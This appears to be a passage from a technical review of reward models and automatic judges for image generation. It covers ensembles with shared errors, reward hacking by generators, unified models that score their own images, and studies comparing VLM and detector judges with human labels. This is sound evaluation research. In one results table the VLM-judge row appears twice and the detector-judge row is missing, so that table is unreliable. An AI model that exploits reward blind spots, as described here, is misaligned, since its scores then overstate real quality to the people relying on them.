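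Even the pretraining ensembles had errors that all members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to about 50% after training against the ensemble, or against three of its five members individually. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual agreement, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since fewer claims meant fewer possible errors. The ensemble could not detect these problems because all its members scored the changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs move far from the training data.

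Separate pretraining turned part of the common-mode error into individual error, which averaging can reduce. The rest remained because the members still had the same architecture, text source and preference data. A similar ensemble for image rewards would be a group of CLIP models from the same family with different weights. Members trained on different data might share less error, but the experiment did not test that.

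### Ensembles of image rewards

Literature searches found no image-reward study that varies pretraining in this way. Such a study would train several CLIP models that differ only in their pretraining seed, fine-tune each on the same image preferences, and compare the ensembles. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) cites the language-model results and recommends ensembles to counter reward hacking in image generators, but it does not test ensembles itself.

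Existing experiments combine ready-made rewards that differ in many respects at once. Kim and colleagues' results for TextNorm are among the most favourable. Across all their prompts, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Using contrasting prompts raised this to 0.780, and adding ImageReward, which has a different backbone, raised it to 0.822. They had lightly tuned the combination on the same benchmark, so 0.822 may be a little high.

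Adding a reward can also make selection worse. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) searched for the best images from FLUX.1-dev and scored the results on T2I-CompBench, which tests prompts with several objects and attributes. In all six categories, selecting by ImageReward alone scored 0.006 to 0.032 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than selecting by an ensemble that included an aesthetic score. The paper partly attributes this to the aesthetic score. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) warns that choosing images by aesthetic score may favor a more attractive image that omits details of the prompt.

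In the search experiments, selecting images by either CLIP score or aesthetic score also lowered the other. Both scores use CLIP's image encoder, so the encoder alone does not determine which errors a search will exploit. In Hong and colleagues' combined run, neither HPS nor the detector reliably penalized distortions, so combining them could not provide a reliable penalty.

### Checking one CLIP-based reward with another

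Many papers train a generator on one reward and report gains on others as evidence that the images really improved. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimizes Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore and reports gains on three "held-out" metrics, HPSv2, CLIPScore and VQAScore. HPSv2 and CLIPScore are based on CLIP, as is PickScore. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trains on rewards made from Stable Diffusion XL and calls PickScore an "external held-out golden metric". Training never used PickScore, but Stable Diffusion XL also contains CLIP-type text encoders.

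A small calculation shows how much such a check can overstate. Take the earlier model in which an evaluator's score is the image's quality q plus a common error c and an individual error u, and assume that all three are independent and normally distributed. If a picker selects images by evaluator 1, the expected gains in evaluator 2's score and in true quality are related by

$$\frac{\text{gain in score 2}}{\text{gain in quality}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}$$

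Suppose that quality has variance 1 and that each evaluator's error also has variance 1, half of which the two evaluators share. The gain in evaluator 1's own score is then twice the gain in quality, and the gain in evaluator 2's score is 1.5 times the gain in quality. Measuring the gain with evaluator 2 therefore removes only half of the overstatement. If the candidates' quality has a variance of only 0.25, the gain in evaluator 2's score is three times the gain in quality.

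A second CLIP-based score can still detect some harm. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and HPS had fallen by 2.8%. Training on human preferences apparently made HPS somewhat sensitive to damage that plain CLIP misses. However, HPS was slow to register the damage. At step 200, it had fallen by less than 0.1%, while CLIP score was already up 3.4%.

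Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and used PickScore and ImageReward in place of human judges. They state that this substitution is meaningful only if the rewards have different weaknesses. They also show a run where the HPS score rises while other rewards and visible quality decline. A fall in a related score is therefore a useful warning, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement because it could also come from errors that raise both scores.

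This also limits attempts to detect reward hacking by checking whether several rewards agree. Ba and colleagues propose measuring the share of images that score higher than the original model's under every reward and the share that score lower under every reward. An image that exploits an error common to all the rewards counts as a success on the first measure.

It is unclear how often such errors occur among the standard rewards. Literature searches found no measured correlations between PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which have different backbones. *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIPScore with three metrics that generate questions about a prompt and answer them from the image. The three correlated moderately to strongly with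 one another but only weakly with CLIPScore. Ross and colleagues used one language model to write the questions for all three and the same vision-language model for most of the answers, which probably explains some of the agreement.

Judging a held-out check would also require human labels, because such correlations can't distinguish shared error from differences in image quality. In the worked example, the two evaluators' scores correlate at 0.75. The correlation would be the same if the evaluators shared no error and image quality varied more, with a variance of 1.5.

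A direct test is more useful for a known blind spot. HPSv2.1 and PickScore were both near chance on Tang and colleagues' position pairs, so a gain in one after training on the other is almost no evidence that objects are in the right place. Papers can at least show such overlaps, as *ReCAST* (2026) does by listing the backbone of every reward it uses and whether that reward influenced training.

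## Models that score their own images

A unified model can generate images and answer questions about them, so it can act as its own evaluator. The generator and the evaluator usually share training data and part of one network, and in some models they also share an image encoder. In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained unified models on the models' own scores, and the images improved on most tests.

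### What the two branches share

A unified model has a generation branch, which turns a prompt into an image, and an understanding branch, which takes an image and a question and produces text. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six such models. In EMU3, Show-o and VILA-U, both branches use the same transformer and image encoder. Janus-Pro shares the transformer but has a separate image encoder for each branch. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, has separate transformers and image encoders for understanding and generation. Its two transformers interact only through attention. BLIP3-o passes the output of an existing vision-language model, such as Qwen2.5-VL, to a separate diffusion network.

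A model's layout affects which errors its branches can share. A mistake in interpreting the prompt can occur in both generation and scoring, as it can when Qwen2.5-VL judges Qwen-Image. A mistake in interpreting finished images affects generation only if the generation branch uses the same image encoder as the scoring branch.

Han, Chen and colleagues asked each model whether its own images matched their prompts. On 300 prompts about position, Janus-Pro rejected 31% of its images and Show-o fewer than 5%. VILA-U rejected up to 58% on one task, so sharing an image encoder does not by itself make a model score its own images leniently.

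Show-o's low rejection rate probably reflects missed errors. On GenEval's position prompts, only 31% of its images are correct. If the same were true here, Show-o would have missed at least 93% of its wrong images, even if all its rejections were justified. This estimate is rough because it combines two prompt sets. It also doesn't show that the two branches share an error, since Show-o might accept wrong images from other models just as often.

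Han, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B and, separately, people check the rejections. Both agreed with more than half of the rejections on most tasks, and the researchers concluded that the models judge images better than they generate them. But the check covered only rejected images, so it does not measure how often the models fail to reject a bad one.

### Scoring with a frozen branch

*SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the understanding branch frozen while it scores images. BAGEL first generates images for the training prompts of T2I-CompBench. An outside segmentation model proposes boxes around objects, and BAGEL's understanding branch checks which matter for the prompt. The branch then gives each region a local score from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality, and the whole image a global score for layout.

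Training uses these stored scores to weight the generator's usual loss. With R for the local score of a region, α for the global score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v for the velocity that the generator predicts and v* for the velocity that leads back to the scored image, the two parts of the loss combine into

$$L = E\left[(\alpha R + \lambda)\,(v - v^*)^2\right]$$

Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.5. A positive weight trains the generator to reproduce a region, and a negative weight pushes it away.

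This formula only mildly penalizes misplaced objects. Suppose a cup and a plate are well drawn (R = 0.95) but on the wrong sides, and the layout scores −0.7. If the rescaling is linear, α is 0.15 and the weight is 0.64, compared with 1.45 for a perfect layout, so the generator still learns from the wrong image, but less strongly. Any image with a layout score of −0.5 or below keeps a positive weight, whatever its local scores. SRUM can make correct layouts more common by giving them more weight, but it can't directly discourage wrong ones.

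### Training the judge on its own verdicts

UniCorn, from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), also has BAGEL write its own prompts. As proposer, the model writes 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including counting and spatial reasoning. As solver, it draws eight images for each prompt. As judge, it writes a short analysis of each image and scores the image from 0 to 10. UniCorn drops a prompt from training if its best image scores below 7.

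The team then fine-tunes the model on four tasks made from these records:

- drawing the best-scoring image from its prompt (5,000 examples)
- recovering the prompt from that image (5,000)
- reproducing the judge's analysis and score (3,000)
- turning a low-scoring image into a high-scoring one (1,000)

The third task trains the judge to repeat its earlier scores, including the wrong ones. If it gave 9 to an image with a spoon for a "no spoon" prompt, the model learns both to draw that image and to score it highly. The cut-off at 7 has a similar effect. When every image for a prompt is wrong, the cut-off removes the prompt only if the judge detects this.

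Han, Fang and colleagues report two failures that fit this concern, one on a long prompt about an empty bed without a cat and the other on a prompt asking for several groups of objects in exact numbers. They say self-play provides little effective supervision for negation and counting, which they consider hard for multimodal models in general.

### Reading the prompt back from the image

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, do not ask for a verdict at all. Their reward, SpectraReward, measures how likely a vision-language model finds the prompt when it is given the image. The model receives image y and then the prompt's tokens x₁ to x_T one at a time, and the reward is the average log-probability of each next token:

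$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t},\, y)$$

Self-SpectraReward takes the probabilities from the generator's own understanding branch. Earlier work also scored a unified model's images by likelihood. *SUDER* (2025) treats drawing and captioning as inverse tasks, and *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) uses token-level scores from the understanding branch.

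Words that are easy to predict whatever the image shows do not distort training. For each prompt, the generator draws 16 images, and the training method compares each image's reward with the group's average. A word that has the same probability for all 16 images cancels out, leaving only the words whose probability depends on the image. In four pairs of images for a prompt about two cats, replacing the two cats with five mainly lowered the probability of "Two".

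The same cancellation applies to blind spots. If the branch assigns "left" the same probability wherever the cup stands, the word adds nothing to the comparison, and the reward neither improves nor worsens the cup's position. Negation could be worse. For "a plate with no spoon", the reward includes the probability of "spoon" after "no". If the branch tends to predict the names of visible objects, an image with a spoon could score higher, and training would then add spoons. Huang and colleagues did not test this case separately.

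The results depended heavily on how the branch was used. When Huang and colleagues asked BAGEL's understanding branch to rate images from 1 to 5, training on the ratings lowered the overall GenEval score from 84.0 to 77.7. Training on the probability that the branch answers "yes" when asked whether an image matches its prompt gave 83.1, and training on the likelihood of the prompt gave 89.5. A model can therefore contain useful information about the quality of its own images even if it judges them poorly when asked directly.

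### Gains on counting and position

The table shows results for BAGEL before and after each kind of training, in percent or on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Scored by | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRUM | Qwen2.5-VL, on T2I-CompBench | 70.4 → 78.5 | 81.5 → 86.9 |
| SRUM | Detector, on GenEval | 81 → 83 | 64 → 64 |
| UniCorn | Probably Qwen2.5-VL, on T2I-CompBench | 70.4 → 83.5 | 81.5 → 88.9 |
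| UniCorn | Detector, on GenEval | 76 → 80 | 50 → 61 |
| Self-SpectraReward | Detector, on GenEval | 74.1 → 84.4 | 71.0 → 81.5 |

SRUM and UniCorn improved more on counting when a vision-language model judged the images than when a detector did, and SRUM showed the same difference on position. The prompts also differed, so the judge may not be the reason. SRUM's result on GenEval is slightly better than it looks, because the scores at least prevented a decline. Training BAGEL on the same self-drawn images without the scores lowered counting to 79 and position to 59.

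BAGEL's position score before training ranges from 50 to 71 across the three papers. Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts first, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The gains are therefore hard to compare between methods.

None of the three papers reports a separate score for negation or a human evaluation of the improved images. UniCorn and Self-SpectraReward both use TIIF-Bench, which contains negation prompts, but the published results combine them with other kinds of prompts. Self-SpectraReward raised BAGEL's TIIF-Bench score, with GPT-4.1 as judge, from 75.2 to 85.1 on short prompts and from 78.6 to 84.3 on long ones.

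### The model's own reward against an outside one

Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL on rewards from its own branch and from eight outside models. The table gives a selection, with each outside model's size in billions of parameters after its name.

| Source of the reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InternVL3.5 (14) | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
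| Gemma 3, pretrained only (12) | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL (30) | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL (235) | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL's own branch | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| BAGEL's own branch, without the generator's image features | 87.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

Using BAGEL's own understanding branch as the reward model gave the best GenEval score and about the same TIIF-Bench scores as using the best outside model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a better match between reward and generator, because the two branches share a tokenizer, a vision encoder and training data. This is not quite accurate, since BAGEL's branches have separate image encoders. The understanding branch can also take features from the generator's encoder, as it does in the main experiments. Without those features, using it as the reward model gave a GenEval score no better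 than using Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters.

The shared image features therefore seem to matter, but perhaps because they contain more detail about number and position rather than because they match the generator. One could test this by using BAGEL's branch to reward a different generator. If it worked just as well there, the match would not be the cause.

A second experiment supports the claim more strongly. OmniGen2 is a unified model whose understanding branch is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Rewards from this branch raised the generator's average over four test scores from 79.7 to 84.9, while rewards from Qwen3-VL, which is newer and ten times larger, raised it to 83.7. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at interpreting images in general. However, Qwen3-VL's rewards led to slightly better results on two of the four scores.

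The other two papers found small differences in both directions. In SRUM, BAGEL reached 88.4 on T2I-CompBench when trained with its own scores as the reward, and 88.0 with scores from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The final judge was also a Qwen2.5-VL model, so it might have favoured the outside reward. For UniCorn, Han, Fang and colleagues also trained the generator on data constructed by Qwen3-VL-235B. This version scored higher than the self-trained one on two of three drawing benchmarks and lower on the third.

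The self-trained version was clearly ahead only on UniCycle, the team's own benchmark (46.5 against 40.0). In UniCycle, the model draws an image and answers questions about it, and then a language model compares the answers with the original prompt without receiving the image. If the model draws the cup on the wrong side but describes it as being on the correct side, the answer still counts as correct. A high score can therefore result from better images or from drawing errors hidden by matching errors in the answers.

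### Entrenched errors or self-correction

A good argument that a model can correct itself is that judging is easier than drawing. A generator has to satisfy all of a prompt's requirements in one image, while a judge can check a finished image one requirement at a time. Suppose a generator satisfies each of five requirements 80% of the time, independently. Only 33% of its images are then fully correct, but ten attempts include at least one fully correct image 98% of the time, so the judge only has to find it.

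*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) gives evidence against this as a general rule. It found that models that generated text well often made errors when answering questions about that text, and that image-understanding models did worse than people on simple questions about generated images. Those models are now old, and the image tests used separate systems to generate and judge. The result is therefore about how hard judging is, not whether generating and judging share errors.

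The opposing view is that self-training entrenches whatever both branches get wrong, because the model trains on mistakes it has approved. Huang and colleagues warn that their closed loop aligns the generator with an understanding branch that may not reflect human preferences. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) has each branch produce challenges for the other, but leaves the scoring to two functions that stay fixed during training. These functions can still have blind spots of their own.

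Both views can be correct for the same model. In the earlier example of hard prompts, an evaluator that missed 60% of errors still raised the share of correct images from 30% to 40%. An average gain therefore shows that the evaluator is better than chance, but it is little evidence of whether the evaluator misses a particular class of errors.

Han, Chen and colleagues had Janus-Pro draw ten images per prompt and fine-tuned it on the ones it was most confident were correct. Its position score, measured with a detector, rose from 16.8 to 23.7, close to the 24.2 reached with outside rewards from another project, T2I-R1. The training also changed Janus-Pro's verdicts on its old images. In about 80% of the verdicts that improved, it now rejected an incorrect image it had previously accepted. But when the old and new verdicts on position differed, Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with the new one only 27%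 of the time. This suggests that the model became worse at judging positions even as it got better at drawing them. The 27% may be based on very few images, since it corresponds to 4 out of 15 or a multiple of it.

The Self-SpectraReward results count somewhat against the idea that self-scoring entrenches position errors. If BAGEL's two branches shared a serious blind spot about position, an outside reward should have helped more than BAGEL's own. Rewards from BAGEL's own branch raised the position score to 81.5, while rewards from Qwen3-VL-30B raised it to 79.8. This does not rule out errors that the outside model shares.

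### The missing measurement

A direct test would compare a model's miss rate on its own wrong images with its miss rate on another model's. Write m(j, g) for judge j's miss rate on generator g's wrong images. With two unified models A and B and the same prompts, the effect of judging one's own images is

$$\Delta = [m(A,A) - m(A,B)] - [m(B,A) - m(B,B)]$$

This difference cancels out each judge's leniency and the difficulty of detecting each generator's errors, as long as the two effects are additive. Suppose A misses 50% of its own errors and 35% of B's, while B misses 40% of A's and 35% of its own. Then Δ is 10 percentage points, which would be evidence of shared errors. The values of m(A, A) and m(B, B) also matter, because a model that misses most of its own errors can't correct itself well, even if Δ is near zero and shared errors are not the cause.

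The measurement would need human labels for the images and separate results for counting, position and negation. Literature searches found no such measurement for image generators. Han, Chen and colleagues came close, since they had Qwen2.5-VL-72B's labels for some of the images that Janus-Pro had passed. They would also have needed each model to judge the others' images.

Related tests on text have given conflicting results. *Verification Mirage* found that vision-language models answering medical questions were much more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studies image captions. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own captions at 0.80 on average and GPT-4o rated them at 0.69, but a judge that is lenient with every model would produce the same gap. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) crossed the models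 that wrote texts with the models that chose among them, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. Preferring one's own text also differs from failing to notice an error in it, so these results cannot replace the test on images.

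## Judges compared with people on the same images

With human labels, a researcher can measure an evaluator's errors separately on correct and wrong images. Bhatnagar used such labels to settle a disagreement between two judges, one built on a detector and the other on a vision-language model (VLM). Both were off by five to six points, one too high and the other too low.

### One trained image against the best of sixteen

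Bhatnagar compared two ways of getting more correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first samples 16 images from the original model and keeps the one scored highest by a VLM, InternVL3.5-8B. The score is the VLM's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. The second generates a single image from a version trained with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on GenEval's detector-based reward.

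The 398 prompts are new but follow GenEval's wording. Of these, 258 use harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognize, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 name everyday objects outside the detector's categories.

The detector judge finds objects with OWLv2, which was not used in training, and applies GenEval's rules. For colours, it uses the same CLIP ViT-L/14 classifier as the reward. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about each object, number, colour and position.

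Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the number of samples, the detector judge's thresholds and one main test, which counts an image as correct only if both judges pass it. On that test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points below the trained model. It scored 9.6 points below the trained model under the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points above it under the VLM judge alone. Bhatnagar then had people label one picked image and one trained-model image for every prompt. The original plan did not include this check, so its result is exploratory.

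The table gives the results for these 796 images in percent. The last two columns list best-of-16 first and the trained model second.

| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct | Trained model correct | Difference | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | −5.5 | | |
| VLM judge | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 |
| VLM judge | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 |
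| Both judges must pass | 58.0 | 68.1 | −10.1 | 77.9 / 87.4 | 11.0 / 7.3 |

For a second check, Bhatnagar used a new random draw of images, this time fixing the plan before the draw. Best-of-16 came out 6.5 points behind when people judged the images, 10.3 points behind with the detector judge, and 3.5 points ahead with the VLM judge.

A judge that is equally inaccurate for both options could not produce these results. Let c be the share of an option's images that are correct, t the share of correct images that the judge passes, and m its miss rate. The judge then reports a score of ct + (1 − c)m. If t and m are the same for both options, the reported difference is

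$$D_{\text{reported}} = (t - m)\,D_{\text{true}}$$

A judge that passes correct images more often than wrong ones, at the same rates for both sets of images, can shrink the difference between the sets but cannot enlarge or reverse it. The detector judge nearly doubled the difference because it passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picked images.

The VLM judge treated correct images from best-of-16 and the trained model alike, but it passed a much larger share of best-of-16's wrong images. Wrong images that passed added about 10 points to best-of-16's score and 4.5 points to the trained model's. If the judge had passed 18.8% of the wrong images from each, best-of-16 would have scored 4.2 points below the trained model, close to what people found.

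### Colour errors and position errors

The detector judge's main weakness is colour. In the first check, its colour test wrongly failed 14.3% of the correct picked images and 6.6% of the trained model's correct images. That gap accounts for 71% of the difference in how the judge treated the two sets, and most of the rest comes from counting. Its position test wrongly failed fewer than 1% of the correct images in either set.

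The VLM judge does worst on the 79 prompts that specify a position. On these, people put best-of-16 behind by 36.7 points in the first check and 39.2 in the second, while the VLM judge put it behind by only 6.3 and 10.1. Across all prompts, the judge's result differs from people's by the equivalent of 24 prompts in the first check and 40 in the second. The position prompts account for all of the difference in the first check and 23 of the 40 in the second.

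A single average score hides how much the results differ by prompt type. The trained model's advantage over best-of-16 came entirely from prompts that specify a position. On the 319 prompts that don't, people found best-of-16 slightly ahead, by 2.2 points in the first check and 1.6 in the second. On prompts that ask for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as "three books and four bottles", best-of-16 led by 18.3 points in both checks.

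In a third check, a person looked through up to eight of the original model's images for each prompt and stopped at the first correct one. For position prompts, the person found a correct image 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. For the other prompts, three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model.

The picker therefore often has no correct layout to choose from and returns the wrong image that looks most convincing to a VLM. A VLM judge then has to find the error in that image.

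### How selection affects a judge

Bhatnagar attributes the VLM judge's leniency to how the images were picked. A VLM preferred each picked image to 15 others, so the wrong ones among them tend to be wrong in ways that VLMs overlook. Making the judge stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 did little to help. In the second check, the share of wrong picked images it passed fell from 40.9% to 40.0%, and the share of the trained model's wrong images it passed fell from 6.7% to 5.6%.

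The two groups of wrong images come from different versions of the generator as well as being selected differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. The original model may make errors that are harder for a VLM to detect. Separating the two causes would require the VLM judge's miss rate on wrong images drawn at random from the original model, which Bhatnagar doesn't report.

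Bhatnagar also tried pickers from other families, on the idea that a judge most easily misses the errors of a similar picker. Under the VLM judge, images picked by Gemma 3 and by the original VQAScore model did 3.2 and 4.5 points worse than those picked by InternVL3.5. When both judges had to pass an image, the gaps were 2.1 and 4.6 points. Because the gaps are similar under both ways of judging, these models may just be weaker pickers.

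The detector judge's problem seems to begin before selection, since the judges did not reject correct images more often after picking. On 80 prompts that a person had labelled earlier, the two judges together passed 78% of correct images drawn at random from the original model, 83% of the correct picked images and 90% of the trained model's correct images.

Selection can raise a judge's error rate even without favouring convincing images. Bhatnagar tested a picker that goes through the images in random order and takes the first one that both judges pass. When it chose from eight images, people rejected 8.4% of its choices that had passed. On the earlier 80 prompts, about 3% of the original model's passing images were wrong. The different prompts may explain part of the increase, and the prompt reweighting described earlier probably explains part of it too, since a prompt the model rarely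 draws correctly now counts as much as an easy one.

### Different encoders, families and sizes

The detector judge and the reward share a CLIP colour classifier, so its weights were an obvious possible source of bias. Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with SigLIP and left the rest of the judge unchanged. For the 167 prompts that specify a colour, the table shows the percentage of the trained model's correct images that each judge passed, minus the same percentage for best-of-16. A fair judge would have a difference of 0.

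| Judge | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with CLIP for colour | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| Detector with SigLIP for colour | 20.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Idefics3-8B | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.5 | 8.4 |

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP made little difference in the first check and removed almost half of the unevenness in the second, so the shared weights can explain at most part of the problem. SigLIP's training resembles CLIP's, so the swap removes only the shared weights. A VLM judge receives the whole image, whereas both classifiers name the colour of each object the detector has found. Bhatnagar suggests that the generator learned to draw colours that such tests recognize easily, but did not test this.

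The original and trained generators have the same text encoders, so an encoder shared with a judge cannot explain why that judge treats them differently. Training on the reward is a more likely cause, and the reward was also the most uneven judge. On the 258 prompts with objects it can recognize, it passed 85.6% of the trained model's correct images but only 61.8% of the correct picked ones. The code that computes the reward during training also swaps the red and blue channels of the images it gives the detector.

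Two other VLM judges were also lenient. The picker and the first VLM judge both use a Qwen3 language model. Idefics3-8B, from a different developer, uses Llama 3.1 and passed 32.2% of the wrong picked images in the first check and 35.7% in the second. It passed 17.7% and 10.1% of the trained model's wrong images. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the first judge, passed 33.1% and 35.7% of the wrong picked images.

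A shared language model therefore cannot be the only reason for the leniency. A shared image encoder is still possible, because Bhatnagar does not identify the encoders in these VLMs, which could be the same or different but similarly trained. Settling the question would take several judges with known encoders, some with the picker's encoder and some without. It would also take results for each image, since three judges can each pass a third of the wrong images without passing the same ones.

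### How firm the results are

Bhatnagar ran many tests, so some were likely to look significant by chance. The Holm correction adjusts for this by making the standard stricter as the number of tests grows. In the first check, it raised the p-value from 0.03 to 0.08 for both the 5.5-point gap that people found and the difference between people and the detector judge. The difference between people and the VLM judge remained significant, with a p-value of 0.03.

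The gap found by people does not depend on the first check, because the second check's one main test, fixed in advance, had a p-value of 0.006. The detector judge's overstatement of the gap is less certain, because in the second check it was within the range expected from chance. Its average over both checks was 4.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.4). The VLM judge understated the gap by an average of 8.0 points (4.6 to 11.6). The trained model's lead on position prompts remained after the correction in all three checks.

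Three people made 6,371 labels across all parts of the study, including those used to set the detector's thresholds. None of them was an author or knew the hypotheses. Two researchers who work on VLMs made nearly all the labels in the three checks, and most images have only one label. Both researchers labelled the same 100 images from the first check and agreed on 98. When another labeller tried to guess which version of the generator had produced an image, 20 of 48 guesses were right, no better than chance.

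Agreement was lower in a separate task with many disputed colours, where two labellers agreed on 361 of 407 images. They disagreed, for example, over whether a cut watermelon was pink. Bhatnagar then wrote rules for such cases, and the judges' apparent colour errors depend partly on rules like these.

The search through eight images is weaker evidence than the other checks. The labellers finished it a day after the deadline set in its plan. They also had up to eight chances to wrongly accept an image from the original model, but only one for the trained model. Such mistakes would favour the original model, so they cannot explain its poor result on position.

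People labelled images from only one generator and one trained version of it. Bhatnagar repeated the main comparison with FLUX.1-dev, without human labels, and the pattern was the same. Best-of-16 was 9.2 points behind with the detector judge and 0.3 points ahead with the VLM judge.

### GenEval's agreement with people, then and later

When GenEval appeared, its verdicts closely matched people's. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. A third of the images came from a CLIP search of web images, and two generators made the rest. GenEval's verdicts matched annotators' 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators themselves. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval's matched it 91% of the time.

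CLIPScore agreed with human judgements on 80% of images overall, slightly less than GenEval, after Ghosh and colleagues had chosen the best pass mark for each task. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours, but GenEval led by 22 points on counting. An overall agreement rate can therefore hide a large difference on the tasks that CLIP handles badly.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer generators and 23,226 annotations. Three people labelled each image. Some generators also received longer versions of the prompts, written by a language model. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people each judged correct.

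| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, longer prompts | People, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
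| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval scores every generator in the table except the oldest lower than people do. The gap is 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so GenEval rejected at least 19% of that generator's correct images. It also gets some rankings wrong. With the original prompts, it scores BAGEL 3.4 points above Gemini, while people score Gemini 5.4 points above BAGEL. With the longer prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of images correct for each of the last four generators, so GenEval's prompts can no longer separate them well.

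Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images that generators produce. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and its rules can reject images with unusual views. If a suitcase stands under a table, for instance, their bounding boxes overlap so much that GenEval will probably mark a correct image as wrong.

The gap between GenEval's scores and people's can grow even if GenEval's accuracy stays the same. If GenEval had always passed 83% of correct images and 17% of wrong ones, in line with its original agreement rate, then by the formula above it would overrate Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 2.6 points, almost exactly as observed. It would underrate Gemini by 14.7 points, most of the observed 17.7. For Qwen-Image and BAGEL, the same calculation predicts larger gaps than people found. As generators improve, GenEval wrongly fails more images and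 wrongly passes fewer, so the two kinds of error stop cancelling out.

GenEval is now a poor measure of strong generators. It also gives an advantage to generators trained on its reward, if they learn to draw images that its detector and colour classifier can handle. Bhatnagar's labels show this advantage. On the prompts with known objects, GenEval's official code passed 83.8% of the trained model's correct images in the first check and 70.4% of the correct picked images.

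A smaller audit supports the same conclusion. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for guiding image generation as it runs, had GPT-5.5 review the 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect, and it judged 190 of them correct. A VLM that tends to pass wrong images would also produce a high number, so human labels would be better evidence.

For their new benchmark, Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with Soft-TIFA, in which a VLM answers a separate question about each element of the prompt. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VLM, Soft-TIFA scored a correct image above a wrong one 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same model. Kamath and colleagues expect separate questions to lose less accuracy as generators change.

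Bhatnagar's VLM judge is also Qwen3-VL-8B and also answers separate questions, yet it passed more than a third of the wrong images that another VLM had picked. Although the two studies use different prompts and scoring, high accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee high accuracy on images selected this way.

### VLM judges in other studies

In other recent comparisons, agreement with people also depends on what the judge has to check. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes automatic judges' agreement with people as moderate, with rank correlations typically between 0.57 and 0.75. It recommends using metrics that take little compute for rough filtering, VLM judges to check whether the content is right, and people to calibrate the results.

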